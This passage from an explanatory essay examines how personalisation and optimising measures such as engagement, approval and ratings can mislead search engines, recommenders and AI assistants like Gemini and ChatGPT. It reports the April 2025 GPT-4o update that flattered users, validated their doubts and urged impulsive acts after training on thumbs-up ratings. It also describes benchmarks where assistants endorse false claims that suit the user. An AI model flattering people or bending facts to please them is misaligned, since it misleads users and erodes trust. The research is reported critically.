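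The same month, Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* announced a version for AI Mode, the conversational part of the search engine. At first, this version connected only to Gmail and Photos.

Both versions started with paying subscribers in the United States. In April, Android Authority reported that Google was opening the Gemini version to subscribers worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with free users to follow. Google also excludes Nigeria, and requires users to be over 18 and have a personal account.

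On 23 November 2026, Stein's *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (2026) invited people to also connect Google Wallet, Google Drive and their Gemini chats to AI Mode. According to a Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Google検索が財布や文書、AIとの会話まで把握、個人情報を活用した検索機能を拡充* (2026), the Drive and Gemini links were due within weeks and Personal Intelligence is reaching Japanese accounts in stages, while Google's help pages limit the Gemini app's Wallet link to the United States.

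People can choose whether to connect these apps and can disconnect them later. Google is also using recent searches more in AI Mode and in AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. Someone planning a holiday can start a new search without repeating details from earlier ones. Hannák and colleagues measured a similar carry-over on Google, but it lasted only ten minutes.

### How Gemini finds personal context

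According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), the main technical difficulty is that a person's data doesn't fit into the model. Gemini 3 can work with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. The system therefore selects and condenses a small part of the record for each request, a technique Google calls context packing.

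Suppose someone asks Gemini for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the trip and the hotel booking, then looks for past restaurant reservations that might show what the person enjoys. It can also draw on photos, earlier chats, search queries and YouTube history. The retrieval builds on embeddings, the lists of numbers that recommenders use to match people with videos. Embeddings can also match a request with a relevant email even if they share no words. Gemini then writes its answer from the request and what it retrieved.

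This could help in the case of the woman who looked up multiple sclerosis for her friend. A recommender that averages her searches into a list of numbers cannot represent why she made them. Gemini can read text, so if her friend had emailed her about his diagnosis, it could in principle infer from the email that she was searching on his behalf. But if the system retrieves only the searches and not the email, Gemini has no better evidence than the older recommender and can make the same mistake.

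Google has also set a limit for sensitive subjects. Gemini is meant to avoid making assumptions about someone's health unprompted, though it will discuss health if asked. If this works, she shouldn't get a holiday plan designed for someone with multiple sclerosis.

### The faults that Google lists

Venkatachary gives an unusually frank list of what still goes wrong. The table shows some of the faults with Google's own examples.

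| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| "Tunnel vision" | A coffee lover asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary focused on coffee shops |
| Another person's tastes taken for one's own | Someone buys heavy metal tickets for a brother and gets suggestions for heavy metal concerts |
| Missed life changes | Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner |
| Purchases treated as final | Gemini recommends the next book in a series, although the person returned the first one |
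| Forgotten corrections | Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week after the person said they don't usually eat steak |

Woodward adds the example of a father with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may assume he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. Google gives no figures for any of these faults, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

Most of these mistakes are familiar inference errors. The brother's concert tickets mislead Gemini as the friend's illness misleads a news feed, and the returned book resembles the washing machine someone has already bought. Better evidence, such as the email confirming the refund, could correct these errors. The forgotten steak is worse in one respect, because the person had already supplied the evidence and the system failed to use it.

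Tunnel vision occurs when Gemini correctly identifies a person's interest but gives it too much weight in answering a request. A request to plan a trip leaves open many more choices than most search queries do, and a strong interest can influence all of them.

### When an inference error becomes a Goodhart failure

These faults can all occur without anyone optimising a measure. They would become Goodhart failures if Google tuned Gemini to a measure that rewarded them.

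Suppose Google tests two itineraries on coffee lovers planning a trip to Australia. The balanced itinerary gets a thumbs up from 60 per cent of them, and the one full of coffee shops gets 70 per cent because it feels tailored to them. After the trip, 80 per cent of those who followed the balanced itinerary are glad they did, compared with only 50 per cent of those who followed the other one. If the engineers keep whichever version gets more thumbs up before the trip, they will make tunnel vision worse while their measure improves.

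Return visits could also be a misleading measure for AI assistants. A person who has to correct Gemini about steak every week sends more messages than someone whose first correction worked. Bing's bug increased queries in much the same way.

Google asks people to give a thumbs down when an answer is too personalised. This should help with obvious errors, such as an itinerary with five coffee shops in one day. It will help less when an itinerary leaves out a museum the person would have loved, because they may never learn of it. Training on this feedback could therefore remove the obvious errors but leave the subtle ones.

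Google says it trains on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce answers, but not directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries. Venkatachary doesn't name the measure used to judge whether a personalised answer is good. The January announcement for AI Mode describes one kind of success, in which its author saw a recommendation for trainers from a brand he had just bought and ordered them instantly. A purchase is some evidence that a recommendation was good, but Google's example of the returned book shows how a purchase can mislead.

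Advertising gives Google another reason to care about purchases. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that the company had revised its promise not to use Gmail, Drive and Photos content for personalised advertisements. The new exception, quoted in The Indian Express' *Google’s AI personalisation could mean more targeted ads based on user data*, applies when people choose to share that data with Google services that support such advertising.

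Google has begun testing ads in AI Mode for people who use Personal Intelligence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*. Summaries and inferences drawn from connected apps may influence which ads these people see, although Google excludes sensitive categories such as health and doesn't give advertisers access to the inbox or photos. Disconnecting an app may still leave saved data in the user's search history, Sood notes.

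These changes bring a commercial measure close to Google's answers, though they don't show that Google tunes those answers to sell things. The mistake about heavy metal could now affect both the concerts Gemini suggests and the advertisements Google shows.

### What happened when ChatGPT learned from approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

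OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

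OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and people in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a model trained towards winning users' approval would do well. The testers' impressions were vaguer than the numbers, but the training hadn't targeted them.

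This is a clearer case of Goodhart's law than Bing's bug, because OpenAI had deliberately made approval part of the target. But the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, it includes no figures, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions search history. The company found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

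OpenAI said in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Bing and YouTube also moved towards longer-term measures. Measuring long-term satisfaction would probably help with flattery that people soon find tiresome, but some people may stay satisfied for years with an assistant that always takes their side.

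### False answers that fit the user

A personal history gives an assistant more material for guessing what someone wants to hear. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for excessive personalisation, includes a user who works for an electric car company and asks whether everyone should switch to electric cars immediately, since they produce zero emissions "in all cases". The test is whether an assistant that knows about the user's job will agree with this false claim.

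In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's history can make a model's answers to factual questions wrong. They count an error as caused by personalisation if a model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions across 500 users. Half of the questions can be answered only from the user's past chats, and half concern general facts that the chats shouldn't affect.

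They tested three fairly small open models with four methods of adding a history to the prompt. They also built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the history is distorting an answer. A strict version of their remedy cancels the history's influence when the detector's score is high enough. A mixed version does the same, but at lower scores it slightly increases or decreases the influence. The table shows their results averaged over all 12 combinations of model and method.

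| Use of the history | Correct on personal questions | Correct on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 36.0% | 24.3% |
| Strict remedy | 30.6% | 79.4% |
| Mixed remedy | 34.7% | 78.9% |

The models could therefore answer many more of the factual questions once the history stopped interfering, and the mixed remedy made them only slightly worse on the personal ones. Adding more history also made factual answers worse, whereas longer histories improved the ranking of results in Yoganarasimhan's study of web search.

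Sun and colleagues built the benchmark to expose this fault, and the models they tested are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, so the figure of 24.3 per cent doesn't mean that assistants with a memory get three quarters of facts wrong. They personalised the models only by adding history to the prompt, without any further training to win approval, so the errors are closer to Google's tunnel vision than to what happened with GPT-4o.

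Sun and colleagues also tested whether such errors might spread to people who rely on an assistant, using software in place of the people. Small language models played students and questioned larger models, their teachers, about 100 facts the students didn't know. Students whose teacher had a user's history in its prompt ended up 10.5 per cent less accurate on average. Real students might check a suspicious answer elsewhere, or they might trust an assistant that seems to know them.

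### What ChatGPT remembers about people

A chatbot's memory can also record a wrong conclusion in plain words. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the entries without a detectable request from the user. (The researchers looked for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests in other words.)

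About 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 per cent contained psychological information, most often a desire or preference. About 35 per cent of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. An AI model did most of this labelling, and it agreed with human labellers on personal data only 74 per cent of the time. Even so, the health finding is a reason to be cautious about Google's similar aim for health information.

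Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories are mostly faithful, with 84 per cent grounded in what users had written. That figure comes from counting shared words, and the text they compared included earlier memories. A stricter check, in which an AI model judged whether each memory followed from the conversations, gave these results:

| Support for the memory | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
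| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

In one weakly supported entry, ChatGPT stored that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for "bands like Nirvana". This is a natural guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else's party. Even a memory that follows closely from a conversation can misrepresent the user, because people ask chatbots things on behalf of others, just as they do with search engines.

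A written memory has an advantage over a list of numbers because the user can read "User likes Nirvana" and delete it. When Google extended personalised search to signed-out users in 2009, those users couldn't view the history Google was using.

### One answer in place of ten links

If a search engine overestimates how much someone loves coffee, it may move a café guide from eighth place to fourth, but the person can still see links about reefs and museums. An assistant that makes the same mistake may write a complete itinerary that leaves out the reefs and museums. The person sees one plausible plan and can't compare it with the rejected options.

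Assistants also write their own web queries, a step that people seldom see. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When these assistants searched the web, the median number of queries per request ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Some of the words in these queries came from earlier in the conversation or from previous search results.

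In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people limited what they learned by searching too narrowly. An assistant could now narrow the search for them. If it had stored the idea that someone feared multiple sclerosis, it might turn a question about a tingling hand into a search for that disease, and its answer might not mention the change. Amani and colleagues also found that some claims in assistants' answers rested on search results the assistants hadn't cited. Their study didn't include Gemini or examine the effect of search histories, so it shows only where such a problem could arise.

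But people can question an assistant, which they can't do with a ranked list. Gemini tries to indicate which personal information it used, and people can ask for more detail if it doesn't. They can also correct it, as Woodward does with "Remember, I prefer window seats". Mynavi News reports that Google plans to add an icon under personalised answers in AI Mode that shows the context behind them, and that people will be able to update this context by saying, for example, that they are no longer vegetarian.

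These corrections depend on the person noticing a mistake and on the system retaining what they said, which Google admits it sometimes fails to do. Gemini can also rewrite an answer without personalisation, so the coffee lover could ask for both versions of the Australian trip and look for museums that appear in only one. Two answers to the same request can differ by chance, so a careful person would request each version several times, much as Hannák and colleagues used duplicate accounts to measure the noise in search results.

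## Which remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

Services have tried better measures and better user controls, and European law has added a right to a feed that doesn't use a profile. Surveys and quality ratings have the best evidence behind them, but they are weak signals, and each can fail in its own way when used as a target. Controls help the people who use them, usually a few per cent of a service's users. A feed without a profile avoids wrong guesses about a person's interests, but it may still rank the most-clicked items highest.

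Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gathered much of the public evidence on better measures in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which followed a one-day workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Some of their evidence comes from published studies and leaked company documents. Outsiders can't check the rest, which unnamed platforms reported at the workshop.

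### Asking people about what they saw

In an item-level survey, a service asks a person about something they have just seen, such as whether a post was worth their time. The service picks people at random, so a small group of very active users can't dominate the results as they can with likes and clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys.

A survey covers only a small fraction of users and items, so the service trains a model to predict the missing answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. In the earlier example with 100 items, choosing by predictions this weak would still yield an item about half a standard deviation better than average, compared with about 2.5 standard deviations when choosing by the real answers.

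The models also learn partly from engagement, so they aren't an independent check on it. If people who finish a video usually rate it highly, a model may predict high ratings for anything people finish, including the frightening videos they regret. Several platforms noted that the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

Even so, predicted survey answers can improve a ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether people would find a political post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention (whether people keep using the service), but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

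The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. On a five-point scale most people choose four or five, so in 2018 YouTube offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Workshop participants also got different answers when they asked whether a post made someone angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

This lets a company choose the question that suits it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked its question about whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. Although reducing misinformation may be a good goal, engineers who choose a survey because it agrees with what they already measure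 can't learn much from it about whether they are measuring the right thing.

A service can instead ask people about their whole experience, but most ranking changes barely affect the answers, so it can't easily use them to judge everyday changes. When Facebook began ranking by "meaningful social interactions", the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5 per cent. Effects on broad outcomes, such as well-being and polarisation, are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations four times out of five, and about 157,000 to detect a shift of 0.01.

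Narrower questions work better. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise general well-being. Questions put to particular groups may also work better, since videos about dieting, for example, may be harmless for most people but very bad for someone with an eating disorder.

### Scoring the items themselves

Services also score items for quality in ways that don't depend on the user. A score may come from paid raters, software trained on their judgements, or a fixed rule, such as one based on how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook.

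Facebook tested such scores by removing some of them from the ranking for a random group of users. The largest effects came from removing the scores that pushed down clickbait and pages crammed with advertisements. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. Similarly, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos cut watch time by 0.5 per cent in the first three weeks but later raised it.

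Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would have favored removing Facebook's quality scores, even if the company's only goal was to increase use of Facebook. But both results measure activity, so they show that quality scores can be good for business in the long run, but not how much users gained.

A related method, called bridging-based ranking, gives more weight to items that appeal to people who normally disagree. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments that only one side engaged with. Twitter used a similar method to choose the notes users attach to misleading tweets, and its researchers found that people rated the chosen notes as more helpful.

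Publishers can game any of these scores if they learn how it works. A site that knows Facebook rewards outside traffic could buy that traffic, and a campaign could run fake accounts on both sides of an argument. These tricks cost more than writing a misleading headline, which gives the scores some protection.

### Inferring value from return visits

Bing's sessions-per-user metric counts every return visit as a good sign. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking at when people return as well as how often. It builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self, and assumes that a gripping session brings people back soon or not at all, while a useful one keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

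In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate at which the person makes further visits. At any moment the rate is

m + sum over past visits of [ a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s) ]

where m is the person's usual rate and s is the time since the past visit. The average number of extra visits that a session directly prompts is a₁ through impulse and a₂ through usefulness. The rates at which these effects fade are b₁ and b₂, and the model requires b₁ to be larger.

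Suppose impulse fades at a rate of 2 per day and usefulness at 0.1 per day. One session is purely gripping, with a₁ = 0.4, and another is purely useful, with a₂ = 0.4.

| Time after the session | Extra visits after the gripping session | Extra visits after the useful session |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Rest of the first week | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Later | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.40 |

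A service that only counted return visits would rate these sessions equally, but the timing of the visits distinguishes them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a record of visits is enough to separate the two effects. Their software infers two embeddings for each person, one for impulsive tastes and one for considered tastes, from what the person saw before each return. It then ranks items by the considered tastes alone.

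Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, where it worked well, so the evidence for it is about as strong as the evidence for the penalties on preference shift. The method also depends on impulse fading faster than usefulness. They acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addictive behaviour, in which someone may keep returning regardless of what the service shows. If a man opens an app every night for three years out of habit, the effect fades slowly, and the software may well count it as usefulness. A service that optimised this measure would then have a reason to build lasting habits, for instance by rewarding unbroken runs of daily visits.

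Google has also changed what it counts. Gizmodo reports that executives Ben Gomes, from search, and Prabhakar Raghavan, from advertising, agreed to replace the number of queries with a measure of "groups of queries". If a group covers all the searches someone makes for one purpose, searching again after bad results no longer raises the total. This resembles the count of tasks that Kohavi and colleagues wanted for Bing. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google search engineer Ryan Moulton warned in 2025 that short-term and long-term measures of usage can move in opposite directions.

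### Human ratings and "teaching to the test"

Google also pays people to rate search results, and combines their ratings into a score called IS. Ratings have an advantage over clicks, because a rater has no reason to click on an alarming headline and can say that the page is poor. But Google trains its ranking software on the ratings too, so Goodhart's law can also apply to them.

*Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), a set of slides shown in the US government's antitrust case against Google, makes this criticism on a slide headed "Teaching to the Test". Oard studies search engines at the University of Maryland. The Justice Department hired him to respond to Google's expert, Edward Fox, so the slides are evidence from one side of a lawsuit.

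The two experts disagreed about how much Google's quality depends on its large store of user data. Fox worked with Google to retrain six parts of its search engine on much less of this data. Their version of IS, which covers the top five positions on the page, fell by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. On the same scale, Google led Bing by 3.9 points. Fox concluded that the difference in user data explained very little of Google's lead.

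Oard argued that the 3.9 points overstated the lead, partly because all six parts had learned from rating data. The software chose the settings of one part, for example, to maximise the ratings. Bing couldn't train on IS, because the measure belongs to Google.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), Oard compared the effect of training on the measure used for evaluation to two driving schools, one in America and one in Britain. Each school's pupils will do better on their own country's test, although they may be equally good drivers. He called the effect natural and said it wasn't deliberate. When the judge asked how large it was, Oard couldn't give a useful estimate, but he doubted that it and two other measurement errors would together cut Google's lead in half.

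Google's lawyer didn't address the point by name that afternoon, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). Under his questioning, Oard agreed that tests with human raters are valuable and that he had no preconceived idea whether an experiment on live users would show a larger or smaller lead. The lawyer also cited Fox's written reply, which said that Google had fixed earlier problems in collecting Bing's pages, but Oard thought this referred to a different fault. After the trial, Google denied that it had degraded search quality, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024) reports, but this general claim about its service doesn't settle whether the score is biased in Google's favor.

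Other evidence in the slides suggests that the result depends on the method. Raters saw every page as it would appear on a phone, although about a third of the queries came from desktop computers. A 2020 Google document reported that when raters compared the two engines' pages side by side, Google was "comparable to Bing" on desktop.

The points are also hard to interpret. Google's Pandu Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from the search engine would lower its score by roughly half a point, which would make Google's lead over Bing nearly eight times as large as the loss from removing Wikipedia. Moulton later said that the comparison was meant to give an intuitive sense of scale, and that to his knowledge nobody had run such an experiment.

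Google's own documents acknowledge the limits of IS. One calls it "an approximation of user utility" and tells staff to look for real value to users, supported by other metrics. Others warn that raters may not understand technical queries and often undervalue fresh results. For example, on the day of an attack in the French city of Nice, people searching for "nice pictures" probably wanted news from the city. A rater could easily miss this, but Google had a system that could detect such changes because it tracked the last day's clicks and other behaviour with a delay of about ten minutes. Ratings and behavioural data can therefore each be used to correct the other.

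Oard suggested estimating the effect of teaching to the test by having Google and Bing each measure both search engines, then comparing the results. If Google led by four points on its own measure and one on Bing's, much of its lead would probably reflect what each company had trained for. A single company can do something similar by keeping a panel of raters whose judgements never enter the training data. This protection will weaken over time if engineers launch only the changes the panel likes.

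### Buttons that few people press

Switching off or deleting a search history is the most direct way to limit what a system can infer. Judging by evidence from Google and Bing, doing so will change ordinary search results very little, but it should affect feeds more.

The best-known independent test of such controls is a 2022 study of YouTube by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Nearly 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension for it. The study compared what YouTube recommended after they rejected a video with what it recommended when their rejections had no effect. Telling YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the viewing history prevented 29 per cent. The dislike button prevented 12 per cent, and "not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or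 viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. It has changed its recommender since then, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Few people use controls like these. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that at most a few per cent of their users did, not counting people who follow or unfollow accounts. Research on Twitter found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Prompts and better placement can raise participation, and one platform had raised it as much as tenfold.

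Defaults make a larger difference. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72 per cent did, but when Meta turned it on for them, 35 per cent left it on. Neither figure measures how many people wanted to hide the numbers, because many had probably never thought about it.

Negative feedback can improve a service for everyone even when people rarely give it. In 2022 Facebook found that people gave negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. It used signals such as clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post to train a model that predicted what people would dislike. Adding this model to the ranking raised the survey score for whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

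When a feedback button affects what other people see, some users will press it to influence that. A 2019 study found Twitter users reporting tweets and accounts to help themselves or a cause. Some platforms now limit how much such signals count, and others have explored giving less weight to users they don't trust. Nobody has this reason to misuse a setting that affects only their own feed, but such a setting can't improve other people's feeds.

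Buttons are a crude way to express preferences. The woman who read about multiple sclerosis for her friend might want to ask for reliable patient guides but nothing frightening. Some workshop participants thought language models could make such requests possible. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes a method for controlling recommenders in ordinary language and includes a study of how users received it. Other participants doubted that people who don't use buttons would write out requests.

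### Profiles that people hold themselves

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the profile out of the platform. People would download their records from several services and give them to their own AI agent. The platforms would still supply the videos or products, but the agent would make the final choice. European data protection law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of their data, and Google, Amazon and others provide tools for exporting it.

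The main advantage of letting people explain their actions to an agent is that they know why they did things. Someone can tell the agent that a search for laptops was for a present, which neither a shop nor a search engine could determine from its data. This helps correct inference errors, probably better than collecting more clicks would.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 15 people. In one task, an agent ranked a list of products that included some the person bought from Amazon over the next three months. With only Amazon records, the agent put at least one of these purchases in its top five in 86.6 per cent of cases. Adding Google records raised this to 90 per cent. In the other task, agents recommended YouTube videos, and participants judged them without knowing which records the agent had used.

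| Videos the person would want to watch | YouTube records only | With records from other services |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| Videos similar to past viewing | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| Guesses at new interests | 45.3% | 58.3% |

The gain for new interests is promising, because people said they wanted these videos and the agent couldn't have learned about them from YouTube alone. But the experiment compared the same agent with more and less data, so it doesn't show that the agent beats the recommenders Amazon and YouTube use, which learn from millions of other customers. The agents also worked from exported records, so the experiment didn't test whether it helps when people explain their reasons.

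The shopping task has a familiar weakness because it scores agents on how well they predict behaviour. If a man regrets half of what he buys late at night, an agent that predicts those purchases will still score well. Moving the profile to his own computer changes who holds the data, but he would still have to choose what the agent aims for. If the agent's supplier trains it on thumbs-up ratings, the agent could learn to flatter him, as ChatGPT did with its users in April 2025.

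There are practical obstacles too. Exporting data takes several steps and produces large files in different formats. If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, that company may see more of a person's life than any single platform did. Wang and colleagues expect that agents will eventually run mainly on people's own devices, and they regard the other difficulties as engineering problems. Even if they are right, the low use of much simpler controls suggests that most people would need such an agent to come already set up.

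### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options people have for changing them. If there are several options, platforms must let people switch between them easily from the part of the service where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system in which the recommendations aren't based on profiling. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

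Disclosure by itself does little to counter Goodhart's law. If a video site said that it gives great weight to watch time, its users still wouldn't know whether watch time tracks anything they value. The statement would also give publishers a clearer idea of what to aim for. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence on whether transparency affects how long people stay with a service, and they didn't examine whether it helps people choose better.

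The right to an option without profiling is a stronger remedy, but its effect depends on how easily people can find the option and keep it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram had offered a feed without profiling, but it was awkward to reach, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when people closed and reopened them. The court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple choice that the apps would remember, and Meta said it would appeal. Given what happened when Meta changed the default for like counts, this reset may have mattered more than the extra taps needed to reach the feed.

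In February 2026 the European Commission also announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender, breached the Act by encouraging compulsive use. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it. But it comes closer to the problem of optimisation than Article 38 does, because it concerns what the service encourages people to do and not just which data it uses.

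A separate law, the Digital Markets Act, bars the most powerful companies from combining personal data across their main services without users' consent. Wang and colleagues note that the Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users consent to this or pay. The rule limits how complete a profile can become, but companies can still try as hard as they like to increase engagement with the data they have.

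### Ranking without a profile

Suppose a news site uses profiles to show a frightening headline about a tingling hand mainly to people who have searched for diseases. A woman who searched on a friend's behalf sees it because the site has wrongly inferred that she is interested in her own symptoms. If she switches to the option without profiling, the site can no longer make that inference.

When a reader turns profiling off, the recommender must still put something at the top of her page. If it ranks stories by total clicks, and 80 of the 1,000 people click the frightening headline while 50 click a sober guide to the same symptom, the frightening headline goes first. She now sees it because it is popular, and so does everyone else who has turned profiling off. The publisher still has a reason to write such headlines, and that reason may be stronger than before, since one headline that works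 on the average reader will reach all of these readers.

Popularity rankings also serve people with unusual tastes less well, because they concentrate viewing on fewer titles, as Zielnicki and colleagues estimated for Netflix. A service that relied on these rankings alone could not run the trial that Besbes and colleagues proposed for finding the fans of a niche, because it would have to remember what each person picked.

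A chronological feed doesn't optimise for clicks, since they don't affect the order of posts. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram tried nearly chronological feeds. Over three months, people using them spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. Part of that increase probably came from losing the quality scores that the usual feeds also used, so it doesn't show that ranking by engagement favours trustworthy sources. A chronological feed also rewards whoever posts most often.

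A service can combine these two designs. A quality score is the same for every viewer, so a feed without profiling can use it, along with the average answer to a survey about each item. The sober guide could then outrank the frightening headline even though fewer people click it. Article 38 allows this design but doesn't require it, so a service that ranks everything by total clicks can also comply.
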